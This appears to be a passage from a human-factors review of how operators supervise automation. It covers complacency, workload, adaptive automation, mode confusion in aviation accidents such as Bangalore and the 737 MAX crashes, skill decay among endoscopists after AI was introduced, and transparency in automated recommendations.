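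The case is a clearer example of overload than of boredom. The co-pilots were not idle beforehand, as they had just changed course to avoid turbulence, warned the cabin crew about it and discussed climbing. Overload therefore doesn't require boredom first. The investigators did think that concentration is lower in cruise, which would have added to the surprise. The pilots' lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude also contributed to the accident, along with workload.

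### Complacency as a way of dividing attention

Air France 447's autopilot sounded a loud alarm when it disconnected. Complacency matters when automation fails silently, because the operator then has to check the automation to notice the failure. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency through attention, although the word suggests laziness or too much faith in the machine. They found that it occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

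The classic evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target on course and managed fuel by hand, while automation watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions that the automation missed. The share of malfunctions that the automation detected stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

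After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were much worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied. According to Gouraud and colleagues, participants detected over 70 per cent of malfunctions when they monitored the systems by hand, but substantially fewer when automation did the monitoring while they worked on other tasks.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This is consistent with people moving their attention to the work that seemed to need it most. If constant reliability had simply made them careless, they would probably have been careless with one task too. The participants were not pilots, so the experiment does not establish how large the effect would be in an airliner.

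*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023), a study for NASA, combined three eye-tracking experiments to test whether people shift their attention away from automation they trust. People who trusted the automation more because of its performance looked at the automated monitoring task less often. Trust based on how the automation worked or what it was for showed no such relationship.

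Three experiments are too few to settle the question. A correlation also cannot show whether trust reduced checking or whether people who checked less saw fewer faults and so trusted the automation more. Eye movements are an imperfect measure of attention too, because someone whose mind is wandering can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

### When checking less is rational

Checking reliable automation takes time from other tasks, so even the best schedule of checks will let some failures go unnoticed for a while. Missing a failure therefore doesn't prove that an operator was checking too little.

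Suppose an operator checks an automated system every T minutes. Let k be the cost of one check, q the chance that a failure begins in any given minute, and h the harm done by each minute that it goes unnoticed. A failure will last on average for half the time between checks before the operator finds it. When failures are rare, the total cost per minute is therefore about

k/T + qhT/2

The first part falls as the operator checks less often, and the second part rises. Their sum is lowest when

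T = √(2k/(qh))

Suppose one failure begins every 500 minutes on average, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed is 10 times as bad as having to make one check. The operator should then check every 10 minutes. If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval becomes 100 minutes. An observer who saw only the longer interval might call the operator complacent.

The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily. If a failure becomes disastrous after five minutes, checking every 100 minutes will usually catch it too late, however little effort each check takes. The system then needs either much more frequent checks or an alarm that works.

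In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson worked out the ideal pattern of checking for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. In their model, this pattern did not depend on the automation's reliability, which differs from the result of the simple formula. Rarer failures therefore do not always justify less checking.

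When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation checked it less efficiently than the ideal, but became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made their checking worse as they gained experience with reliable automation, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that it did not explain the poor monitoring. People may have needed time to learn how to divide their attention. The 1993 result still matters to designers, because a missed failure does the same harm whether the operator was complacent or sensibly attending to other tasks.

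### Does attention shrink when there is little to do?

Complacency concerns where people direct their attention. In their malleable attentional resources theory, human factors researchers Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed that the total amount of attention available also changes, shrinking when a task demands little. When an emergency begins, a person in a quiet job may therefore lack the spare attention that a fixed capacity would have provided.

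In the earlier example, an operator with a capacity of 100 units could handle a fault that demanded 80. If a long quiet spell had reduced that capacity to 60, the same fault would cause overload. How much this matters depends on how quickly capacity recovers. If recovery takes a few seconds, the delay might do little harm in a chemical plant but a lot in a car.

Partially automated cars offer a way to test the theory's starting point that automation leaves people with less to do. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving.

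| Measure | Average difference, in standard deviations | Higher in | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | 0.04 | Manual driving | No |
| Workload, drivers' own ratings | 0.23 | Manual driving | No |
| Workload, physical signs such as heart rate | 0.03 | Automated driving | No |
| Workload, mostly from reaction times | 0.13 | Automated driving | Yes |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | Automated driving | Yes |
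| Doing other things, such as texting | 0.28 | Automated driving | Yes |

Overall, drivers' workload was almost the same with and without automation. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.08 higher with automation to 0.15 higher without it, so even a small average difference is unlikely. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that some studies with null results had gone unpublished, which makes a real difference even less likely.

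This is a problem for the theory, because capacity shouldn't shrink if demand hasn't fallen. But Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers may keep their workload up by looking around or picking up a phone when they get bored, much as people do at a red light. Total workload would then stay about the same even though the driving demands less.

Drivers looked away from the road more often, which supports this idea, and the result held even when Vasta and Biondi excluded glances at the instrument panel. Drivers' ratings also support it. In studies where they had a second task in both kinds of driving, they rated manual driving as more demanding by 0.58 standard deviations. Without a second task, the difference was only 0.06. Automation may therefore free some capacity that drivers notice only when they have another use for it.

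The evidence about other activities is weaker. The difference came mainly from three groups of drivers in simulators, and studies on real roads found no significant increase. Supervising the car may itself be demanding, especially for drivers new to the automation. In a small study by Stapel and colleagues, only drivers with experience of the automation reported less workload when using it.

Drivers responded slightly more slowly to extra signals when the automation was on. Researchers usually interpret slower responses as a sign of higher workload, but they could also occur if low demand had reduced drivers' capacity. Vasta and Biondi therefore advise researchers not to rely on reaction times alone.

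The meta-analysis also does not test the theory's main prediction. Vasta and Biondi excluded studies of takeovers alone, so their averages cover normal driving and not the moment when demand jumps. A proper test would compare people who had different workloads before the takeover but were equally attentive and equally aware of what was happening. Otherwise, a slow takeover might be due to the driver looking at a phone rather than to the earlier workload.

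### One operator, several ships

When automation leaves an operator with spare time, an employer can ask them to supervise more machines. This can relieve boredom, but it also makes it more likely that several machines will need intervention at once.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes how operators on shore may run autonomous ships. They may steer a ship directly (remote control) or monitor it and intervene only when necessary (remote supervision). Some supervisors decide for themselves when to take over, while others stand by until the system asks for help. The review found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when an operator moves from supervising to controlling.

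Suppose one operator supervises six ships, and each needs help 5 per cent of the time. Helping them takes 30 per cent of the operator's time on average. But if the ships' problems are unrelated, two or more will need help at once about 3.3 per cent of the time, or 16 minutes in an eight-hour shift.

But the problems may well be related, because fog or a lost satellite link can affect several ships together. In the extreme case, all six need help during the same 5 per cent of the time. The average demand is still 30 per cent, but for 24 minutes in each shift the operator must deal with six ships at once. An employer who set the number of ships by average workload would miss this peak. The operator also has to learn each ship's position and surroundings before taking over, and helping one ship delays help to the others.

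### Overseeing AI in cyber operations

Cybersecurity analysts face a similar problem with alerts. Software can now investigate suspicious activity and explain its conclusions step by step, but faster than anyone can read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists both fatigue from tedious oversight and overload from long, complex outputs among the problems designers of AI agents need to prevent, so a reviewer can be bored and overloaded in the same job.

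*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey by the security company Vectra AI, which found that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams could not deal with 67 per cent of these alerts and said 83 per cent were false. If those figures applied to one team that chose alerts at random, it would deal with only about 250 of roughly 760 genuine ones. Analysts do not choose at random, but if they learn to ignore a kind of alert that is usually false, they will sometimes ignore a real attack.

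Conklin and colleagues propose a submarine system in which a sailor who already tracks nearby vessels and plans weapon use would also watch a security display for nearly 1,000 connected devices. The display can show a warning of hidden malicious software next to a notice about an outdated printer. Some alerts never clear because their cause is built into the system.

Most tools for sorting alerts consider only how risky each one seems. The proposed system would also estimate how busy the sailor is from data the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as high workload, while sailing deep would usually count as low. The system would estimate the submarine's exposure to attack separately, mainly from whether its communications are active.

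The two estimates can lead to opposite decisions. During a quiet period with communications open, the sailor has time and an attack is more likely, so the system would show more alerts. While the submarine is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, the system would hold back less important alerts. It could handle and record each alert automatically, ask the sailor to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, ask for a full review, or send the alert to experts on shore if communications allowed.

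Hiding alerts from a busy person could encourage complacency. Conklin and colleagues would therefore keep every hidden alert for later inspection and occasionally make the sailor review one that the system could have handled. Their estimate of the sailor's capacity excludes some signals that an attacker might manipulate, such as how fast the display changes, but it includes the volume of alerts, which an attacker might be able to inflate.

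The work is a design with no experimental findings. Conklin and colleagues have not tested their central claim, that their rules predict when people review alerts badly, and they call it a hypothesis. If it is false, the design would have little advantage over tools that sort alerts by risk alone.

### Changing the division of work

The submarine system is an example of adaptive automation, which changes the division of work between person and machine as conditions change. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues' *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, an early account of the idea, describes it as a possible way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. An adaptive system estimates the person's workload from some signal, then takes over a task or gives one back. In air traffic control, for example, a computer might count the aircraft in a sector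 and, when the count suggests the controller is close to overload, take over routine handoffs until traffic falls.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's body | Heart rate or brain activity | Sensors can be intrusive, and the signals also change for other reasons |
| Performance | Missed or late handoffs | The system reacts only after performance has fallen |
| An event | An emergency alarm | The event does not show how busy the person already is |
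| Surroundings | Number of aircraft in the sector | The same traffic may be easy for one controller and hard for another |

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, including some in which people could change the division of work themselves. On average, adaptive automation reduced workload by about 0.50 standard deviations and improved performance by about 0.35. Measures related to safety, such as recovery from failures, improved by about 0.30. Systems that responded to the person's state had the strongest effects, while those that responded to falling performance had the weakest and least consistent effects.

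Johnson's averages combine studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and studies that compared it with manual work. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having any automation at all, rather than from changing it at the right moment. This means the averages don't show how much adaptation would add for a designer who already plans to use fixed automation. The figures are also approximate.

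Adaptive automation can also help when people have too little to do. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces an experimental finding that periodically returning a task to the operator prevents complacency. The model provides a possible explanation for that finding, but not separate evidence for it. Johnson describes an experiment by Kaber and Endsley in which periods of adaptive automation improved performance on a second monitoring task, although overall output depended mainly on the level of automation.

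A system that estimates workload accurately can still give mostly false reports of overload if overload is rare. Conklin and colleagues report that combinations of body sensors have estimated workload with more than 90 per cent accuracy in the laboratory. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time both when a person is overloaded and when they are not, and that the person is overloaded for 50 minutes out of 1,000. The system would correctly report overload in 45 of those minutes and falsely report it in 95 of the other 950. About two-thirds of its reports would therefore be false, and acting on every one would often take work away from someone who was coping well.

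A system can estimate workload correctly and still hand over a task at the wrong time. If it takes over a task when workload reaches a threshold and returns it as soon as workload drops below that threshold, this may push workload up again, and the system may keep switching back and forth. Johnson mentions a study in which frequent or unexplained changes made people distrust the automation. In other experiments, systems that took over when performance fell sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. Some operators may have worried about losing control after a small mistake they could have corrected.

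Every handover also adds work, because the person has to notice the change and, when taking a task back, find out what state it is in. If the change is unexpected, the person may leave a problem alone because they think the automation is handling it. Letting people decide when to hand over tasks avoids some surprises, but it gives them another decision to make when they are already busy. In Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic experiment, students recovered less well from missed conflicts when their workload was above their own average, so a handover at such a moment could do harm.

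Adaptive automation also requires a machine that can do the work it takes over. Air France 447's autopilot disconnected because it had lost reliable speed measurements, just when the crew were least able to take on another task. A system that detected the crew's overload could not have handed the flying back to that autopilot, but it might have helped with other work, such as silencing the altitude alert or picking out the fault messages that mattered.

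## How operators lose their mental model and their manual skill

When an autopilot disconnects, the crew needs to know what the aircraft is doing, how its systems will behave and how to fly it by hand. Long reliance on automation can weaken all of this knowledge and make it harder to take over. Researchers call this difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem, because the operator has stopped acting directly on the process. The term covers losses that have different causes and develop at very different speeds.

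### Picture, model and skill

The operator's current picture is also called situation awareness. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists a fatal example of its loss, from Miami in 1972. The crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were preoccupied with what seemed to be a landing gear fault when a light force on the control wheel disengaged the autopilot's altitude hold. They did not hear the altitude alert, and the aircraft descended into the ground. They could have climbed away by hand if they had noticed their altitude.

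A pilot's mental model carries over from one flight to the next. Manual skill is separate, because a pilot can know where the aircraft is and how its systems work but be out of practice at flying it by hand.

| What the operator loses | How fast | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Current picture | Seconds to hours, depending on how fast the situation changes | Freeze a simulation and ask what is happening and what will happen next |
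| Mental model | No general rate; it may stay incomplete for years or become wrong overnight | Ask people to predict what the system will do, or set a task that exposes a wrong belief |
| Manual skill | Usually weeks to years without practice | Take the automation away and score the work |

An airliner flying at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles a minute. A controller who remembers only where it was will be wrong by 5 nautical miles, a common minimum separation, in less than 40 seconds. In a slow chemical process, an operator's memory of the plant's state might be good enough for an hour. This picture of the current situation is also quicker to rebuild than the mental model or manual skill, because the operator can often recover it by looking around.

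The time someone takes to resume control can reflect any of these losses, so it doesn't show which one is to blame.

### Losing the picture in a single session

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris ran an experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem that compared five conditions in a simulated car navigation task. In one, people made every decision unaided. In the other four, an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, either gave recommendations, acted if the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or decided and acted alone. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide for themselves.

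People who had used full automation took longer to make decisions after the failure than those who had worked manually, and lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Leaving people some control reduced the problem. Automation mainly affected their understanding of the situation, while they still perceived the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. If people had stopped paying attention, they should have missed the facts as well.

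The experiment helps separate the loss of the mental model from the loss of manual skill, because one session is too short for a skill to fade. But it used a simple task, and the link between awareness and decision time is a correlation.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a later experiment that measured awareness and recovery separately. Thirty students tried to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, with ten different divisions of work between person and computer. In two of their four ten-minute trials, the automation handed control back to them three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the simulation froze three times, and the students answered questions about what they had seen, what it meant and what would happen next.

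According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people recovered less well from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions. They had lower workload and better situation awareness when the computer had been choosing between options. Situation awareness therefore doesn't fully explain how well people take over after a failure.

The improvement in awareness also fits poorly with Onnasch and colleagues' suggestion that the greatest harm begins when automation selects actions. This may be because the students had to divide their attention among many boxes, so handing over the choices left them more time to look at the screen.

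### The wrong mode at Bangalore

Many machines respond differently to the same input depending on their mode. Mode confusion occurs when someone is wrong about which mode a machine is in or what a mode does. It can come from a poor picture of the machine's current state, a poor mental model of how it works, or both.

In a simple case, pilots of some aircraft enter either a descent rate or a descent angle in the same window, so one number can have two meanings. Gawron reports evidence that an Air Inter crew, whose aircraft crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992, had selected 3,300 feet a minute when they meant 3.3 degrees. At 145 knots, 3.3 degrees is about 850 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as intended. A crew at San Diego had made a similar mistake in 1990 but caught it in time.

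Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a less visible case, the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was in a mode called open descent, which sets the engines to idle and maintains speed by lowering the nose. The automation also does not apply any altitude limits the pilots have programmed. The mode is useful for losing height quickly but dangerous near the ground, because the aircraft can descend steeply and the engines need time to regain power.

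A pilot could enter open descent in three ways:

- by selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob
- by pulling the speed knob while the aircraft was in a mode called expedite
- by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the previous one

At Bangalore, the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previously selected altitude, so the automation had begun to level off. The pilot then selected a lower altitude, which at that moment also changed the mode. The crew discovered what had happened only 10 seconds before impact, with the engines at idle.

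Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to the selected altitude and so did not expect the mode to change. A pilot who expects no change has little reason to check the mode display, and can therefore be wrong about the current mode even when the screen shows it correctly.

### Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots

Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort it at 40 knots with the autothrottle, which controls engine power, switched on.

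Below 64 knots, the autothrottle moves the throttle levers to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it moves them forward again. Above 64 knots, it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. A pilot aborting a takeoff at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle, but one aborting at 80 knots does not.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. Three of them realised their mistake when the researchers asked about the autothrottle directly. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for. Some pilots said afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand, but Sarter and Woods doubted that someone who did not expect the levers to move would think of this.

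The pilots only described what they would do. In a real aborted takeoff, some might have felt the levers move and responded. The result is good evidence of a gap in their mental models, but it doesn't show how often an aborted takeoff would go wrong.

The pilots also had to explain how to leave the automatic approach mode if they needed to change course late to avoid a collision, when the aircraft was already following the radio signals that guide it to the runway. Only three knew all three methods, another three knew two, and seven knew none. The remaining seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not, which could have delayed them in an emergency.

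### Why experience leaves gaps

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. Experience also helped. Five of the six trainees, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots, entered a new target at least once and forgot to activate the mode that would make the aircraft follow it. The remaining gaps mostly concerned unusual situations, and many probably involved things the pilots had never learned rather than things they had forgotten.

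Automation gives people fewer chances to learn by acting. A pilot flying by hand moves a control and sees how the aircraft responds, so each movement tests the pilot's mental model of the aircraft. A pilot who programs a descent sees whether the aircraft reaches its target but may learn little about how the computer planned the descent.

Sarter and Woods also surveyed 737-300 pilots at one airline about times when the flight management system, which plans and flies the route, had surprised them. Twenty-five reports came from pilots who could not visualise the vertical path the computer had calculated. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew had not entered the new altitude in the computer. The aircraft then failed to descend at the point shown on the display, and its speed dropped from 280 to 190 knots while the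 pilots worked out why. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the calculated path.

Routine success doesn't correct a false belief about a rare condition. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, provide a way to show this. In their framework, a person considers several possible models of an automated agent and gives each a probability. The person's estimate of the chance that the agent will do what they want is

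P(success) = Σ P(success | m) × P(m)

where m is one of the possible models and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. Trust rises with this estimate.

Suppose a pilot is 90 per cent sure that the throttle levers will stay where they are put, and 10 per cent sure that they may move forward again. Without disconnecting the autothrottle, the chance of stopping safely is 99 per cent if the levers stay put and 20 per cent if they may move. The pilot therefore estimates the chance at 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 91 per cent, but the levers can in fact move, so the true figure is 20 per cent. A thousand normal takeoffs would not change the estimate, because they would go well under either model, but a single slow-speed abort in which the levers moved forward could bring it close to 20 per cent.

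Zahedi and colleagues found that changing people's beliefs about an agent changed how much they trusted it. People do not update their beliefs as neatly as the formula implies, but the example shows why an operator can have a long and successful career and still hold a serious misunderstanding.

A software change can also make a correct mental model wrong, and unlike a fading skill, the outdated knowledge may feel as reliable as ever. In Sarter and Woods's survey, 54 reports concerned data that the computer had rejected, mostly because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. A pilot could enter an altitude limit correctly for one version and have another version reject it. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right format. These problems often arose under time pressure and sometimes contributed to aircraft breaking altitude limits.

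The survey is better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how common they are. Only 135 of 887 pilots replied, and pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. Of those who replied, 45 per cent agreed that the system still had modes or features they did not understand, as did 51 per cent of those with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft.

### Twenty-six accidents and incidents

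Gawron's list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents includes the crashes at Bangalore and Strasbourg and the 1972 crash near Miami. Gawron describes the cases but does not calculate how common each problem was. Another researcher later sorted the cases into categories.

| Problem | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The crew lost awareness or were out of the loop | 58% |
| The crew had trouble directing the automation | 36% |
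| The crew were confused about what the automation was doing | 27% |
| Complex logic did not behave as expected or did not suit the situation | 61% |
| The crew selected the wrong mode or disengaged the system by accident | 38% |
| Wrong inputs made the automation act incorrectly | 8% |

The first three rows describe the crews' difficulties and add up to 121 per cent, and the last three describe what contributed to them and add up to 107 per cent, so some cases must belong to more than one category. The figures are also slightly unreliable, because no whole number of cases out of 26 comes to 36 per cent.

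The crash of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 at San Francisco in 2013 shows how the categories overlap. US investigators found that the pilot flying had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, and that the crew did not monitor their speed adequately. Boeing's documentation and the airline's training had not adequately described the automation's complexities, and the pilot had too little training in visual approaches. A poor picture of the situation, an incomplete model and weak manual skill could all have played a part, and fatigue probably made matters worse.

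The shares don't show how often automation causes accidents, because Gawron chose cases in which it was involved. Automation also mattered more in some cases than in others. For a runway overrun in Chicago in 2005, Gawron notes only that the pilot was slow to use reverse thrust. Twenty-four of the 26 cases date from 1972 to 1996, so the list provides little evidence about newer aircraft.

Insurance Journal (2018) cites a 2013 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report, which found that more than 60 per cent of 26 accidents over a decade involved pilot errors after an abrupt change in automated systems. This set of accidents is different from Gawron's.

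Mode problems can appear much less often in voluntary reports than in accident investigations. Gawron cites an earlier FAA review of accidents, incidents and confidential reports, which identified a lack of mode awareness in only 6 per cent of reports. The reviewers suggested that pilots have difficulty reporting something they were not aware of.

### The system that 737 MAX pilots did not know about

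Boeing did not explain the 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) in the pilots' manuals or training, so pilots had no opportunity to understand it. MCAS automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. It relied on a single sensor at a time and operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

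Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators reported in 2019 that a miscalibrated sensor had been reading 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. The investigators listed the lack of guidance on MCAS as a contributing factor.

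The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew did not know about MCAS either, but they switched off the electric motor that moves the tail surface and landed safely. Pilots could therefore recover without a mental model of the system, but they had to recognise the symptoms in time, and that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by activating MCAS, but had not simulated the sensor fault that could trigger it. The test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and the speed and altitude alerts that the fault would also produce. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond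 in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to deal with the fault. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after the same kind of false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Its crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail surface, as the instructions said, but could not move the surface by hand at the speed they were flying. They later restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing about a system may therefore not be enough if the crew don't also know how the aircraft will respond to the remedy.

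### How quickly manual skill fades

In 1980, Wiener and Curry asked how quickly manual skills deteriorate, in a list of problems that Gawron reproduces. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined experiments in which people learned a task and then stopped doing it. Performance hardly changed within a day but was 1.4 standard deviations lower after more than a year. It declined less on physical tasks than on those that depended mainly on thinking.

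In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised these skills. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Testing only whether pilots can hold a steady course by hand might therefore miss the skills they are losing.

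Casner and colleagues tested the pilots at one point in time, so they could not observe skills fading. Some pilots may never have been good at the tasks they found difficult.

A 2025 study of colonoscopy comes closer to measuring a change. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during the procedure. The 19 experienced endoscopists in the study continued to do some examinations without AI. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

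| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If lost skill explained the whole drop, endoscopists working without AI would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

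Budzyń and colleagues could not establish that using AI caused the difference, because they did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI or avoid it. Something else may have changed at the same time, such as each endoscopist's workload or the patients they saw. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every other factor.

The last row of the table is a reason for particular caution. Randomised trials have generally found that AI increases detection, yet examinations with AI found adenomas less often than unaided examinations did before AI was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been searching less carefully even with AI switched on.

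Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to highlight something, a habit that is perhaps easier to drop than a skill is to relearn. Testing the same endoscopists again after several weeks without AI would help distinguish these explanations. Showing that AI caused the decline at all would require a randomised trial.

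### Can overload cause these losses?

Some writers on automation claim that overload degrades an operator's mental model. This is plausible for the operator's picture of the current situation, which needs attention to stay up to date. A surge of work after a failure takes up that attention just as the situation is changing fastest.

Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment by Willems and Truitt in which air traffic controllers answered questions about the traffic more slowly when they only watched it than when they controlled it. When only watching, they also recalled less as traffic increased. This supports the claim, but not conclusively. More traffic also means more to remember, so recall could fall without any overload. Being out of the loop could also have made them more sensitive to heavy traffic than controllers doing their usual job.

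In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, students dealt with fewer boxes when both they and the computer proposed strategies than when only the students did. Kaber and Endsley thought the extra work might have overloaded the students. The lower output doesn't show that the students understood the situation less well.

A few minutes of overload are unlikely to erase a lasting mental model, but they may keep someone from using it. For example, a pilot who knows how the autothrottle works may fail to think of it in time. Knowledge can also go unused without overload. Some pilots in Sarter and Woods's study could explain the autothrottle correctly after the flight but had not applied that knowledge when asked about the aborted takeoff, at a quiet moment before it began.

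Repeated overload could damage a mental model more slowly by preventing people from learning. A pilot who is too busy to notice an unexpected mode change cannot find out why it happened, so the existing error in the pilot's mental model remains. None of the experiments above tested this over weeks or months.

Overload can also make a pilot fly badly while it lasts, but a pilot who flies well again once the workload falls has not lost the skill. If operators cope with constant heavy workload by handing more tasks to automation, their skills may fade from lack of practice, which is again an indirect effect.

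Researchers could separate these effects by testing the same people several times. They would ask participants about the situation during a busy period and again once it had calmed down. On another day, they would test how well participants could predict the automation's behaviour and perform the task manually. If only the answers during the busy period were poor, overload would have impaired participants' awareness of the situation but not their mental model or manual skill.

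## What transparency shows the operator, and what it does

Pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey could see that their aircraft had not begun its descent, but not how the computer had calculated the path. Designers use transparency to close gaps like this, showing the operator what the automation is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts. They hope this will help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. In experiments so far, it has helped people accept good advice much more than it has helped them reject bad advice.

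### Three levels for one recommendation

Many designers use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published through the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Its three cumulative levels are the automation's goals and proposed action, the reasons for that action, and the outcome it projects if the operator agrees.

Suppose an operator must send either an uncrewed aerial vehicle or an uncrewed ground vehicle to search a stretch of coast, and software recommends the aerial one. The display might show the following.

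| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and proposed action | Send the aerial vehicle. Speed counts for 60 per cent of the choice, staying hidden for 30 and saving fuel for 10 |
| 2 | Reasons | The aerial vehicle needs 12 minutes, plus 6 for a headwind. The ground vehicle needs 20 |
| 3 | Projected outcome | The aerial vehicle will arrive in about 18 minutes with a third of its fuel left, or in 21 minutes if the wind strengthens |

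Suppose rain will delay the aerial vehicle by another 5 minutes, but the software has left this out. The aerial vehicle will actually arrive after 23 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. An operator who sees only level 1 has to redo the whole calculation to find the mistake. At level 2, the operator can compare the map, which shows wind and rain, with the calculation, which includes only wind. The level 3 projection contains the same mistake because the software bases it on the same incomplete data. Transparency can therefore expose an error only if the operator has independent information to check the software's output against.

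Real displays do not separate the levels so neatly. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) classed the weather and other conditions used in a calculation, along with their projected effects, as level 3, although these are also reasons for the recommendation. Most experiments are better suited to comparing more detail with less than to comparing one level with another.

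A confidence figure gives the chance that the advice is right without showing how the software reached it. It overlaps with level 3, which can include uncertainty, but Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) treat it as a separate kind of information in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. An operator who learns that a recommendation has a 60 per cent chance of being right knows to be careful but doesn't know where to look for a mistake.

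Designers can also disclose limits in advance, for example by telling operators during training that the software often underestimates the effect of rain. The operator then has to remember the warning and recognise when it applies.

### Why the reviews disagree

Three reviews differ on how well transparency works. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed published experiments and found that people often used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis of 89 experiments found improvements in both accuracy and speed. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of only ten studies found no reliable average gain in task performance.

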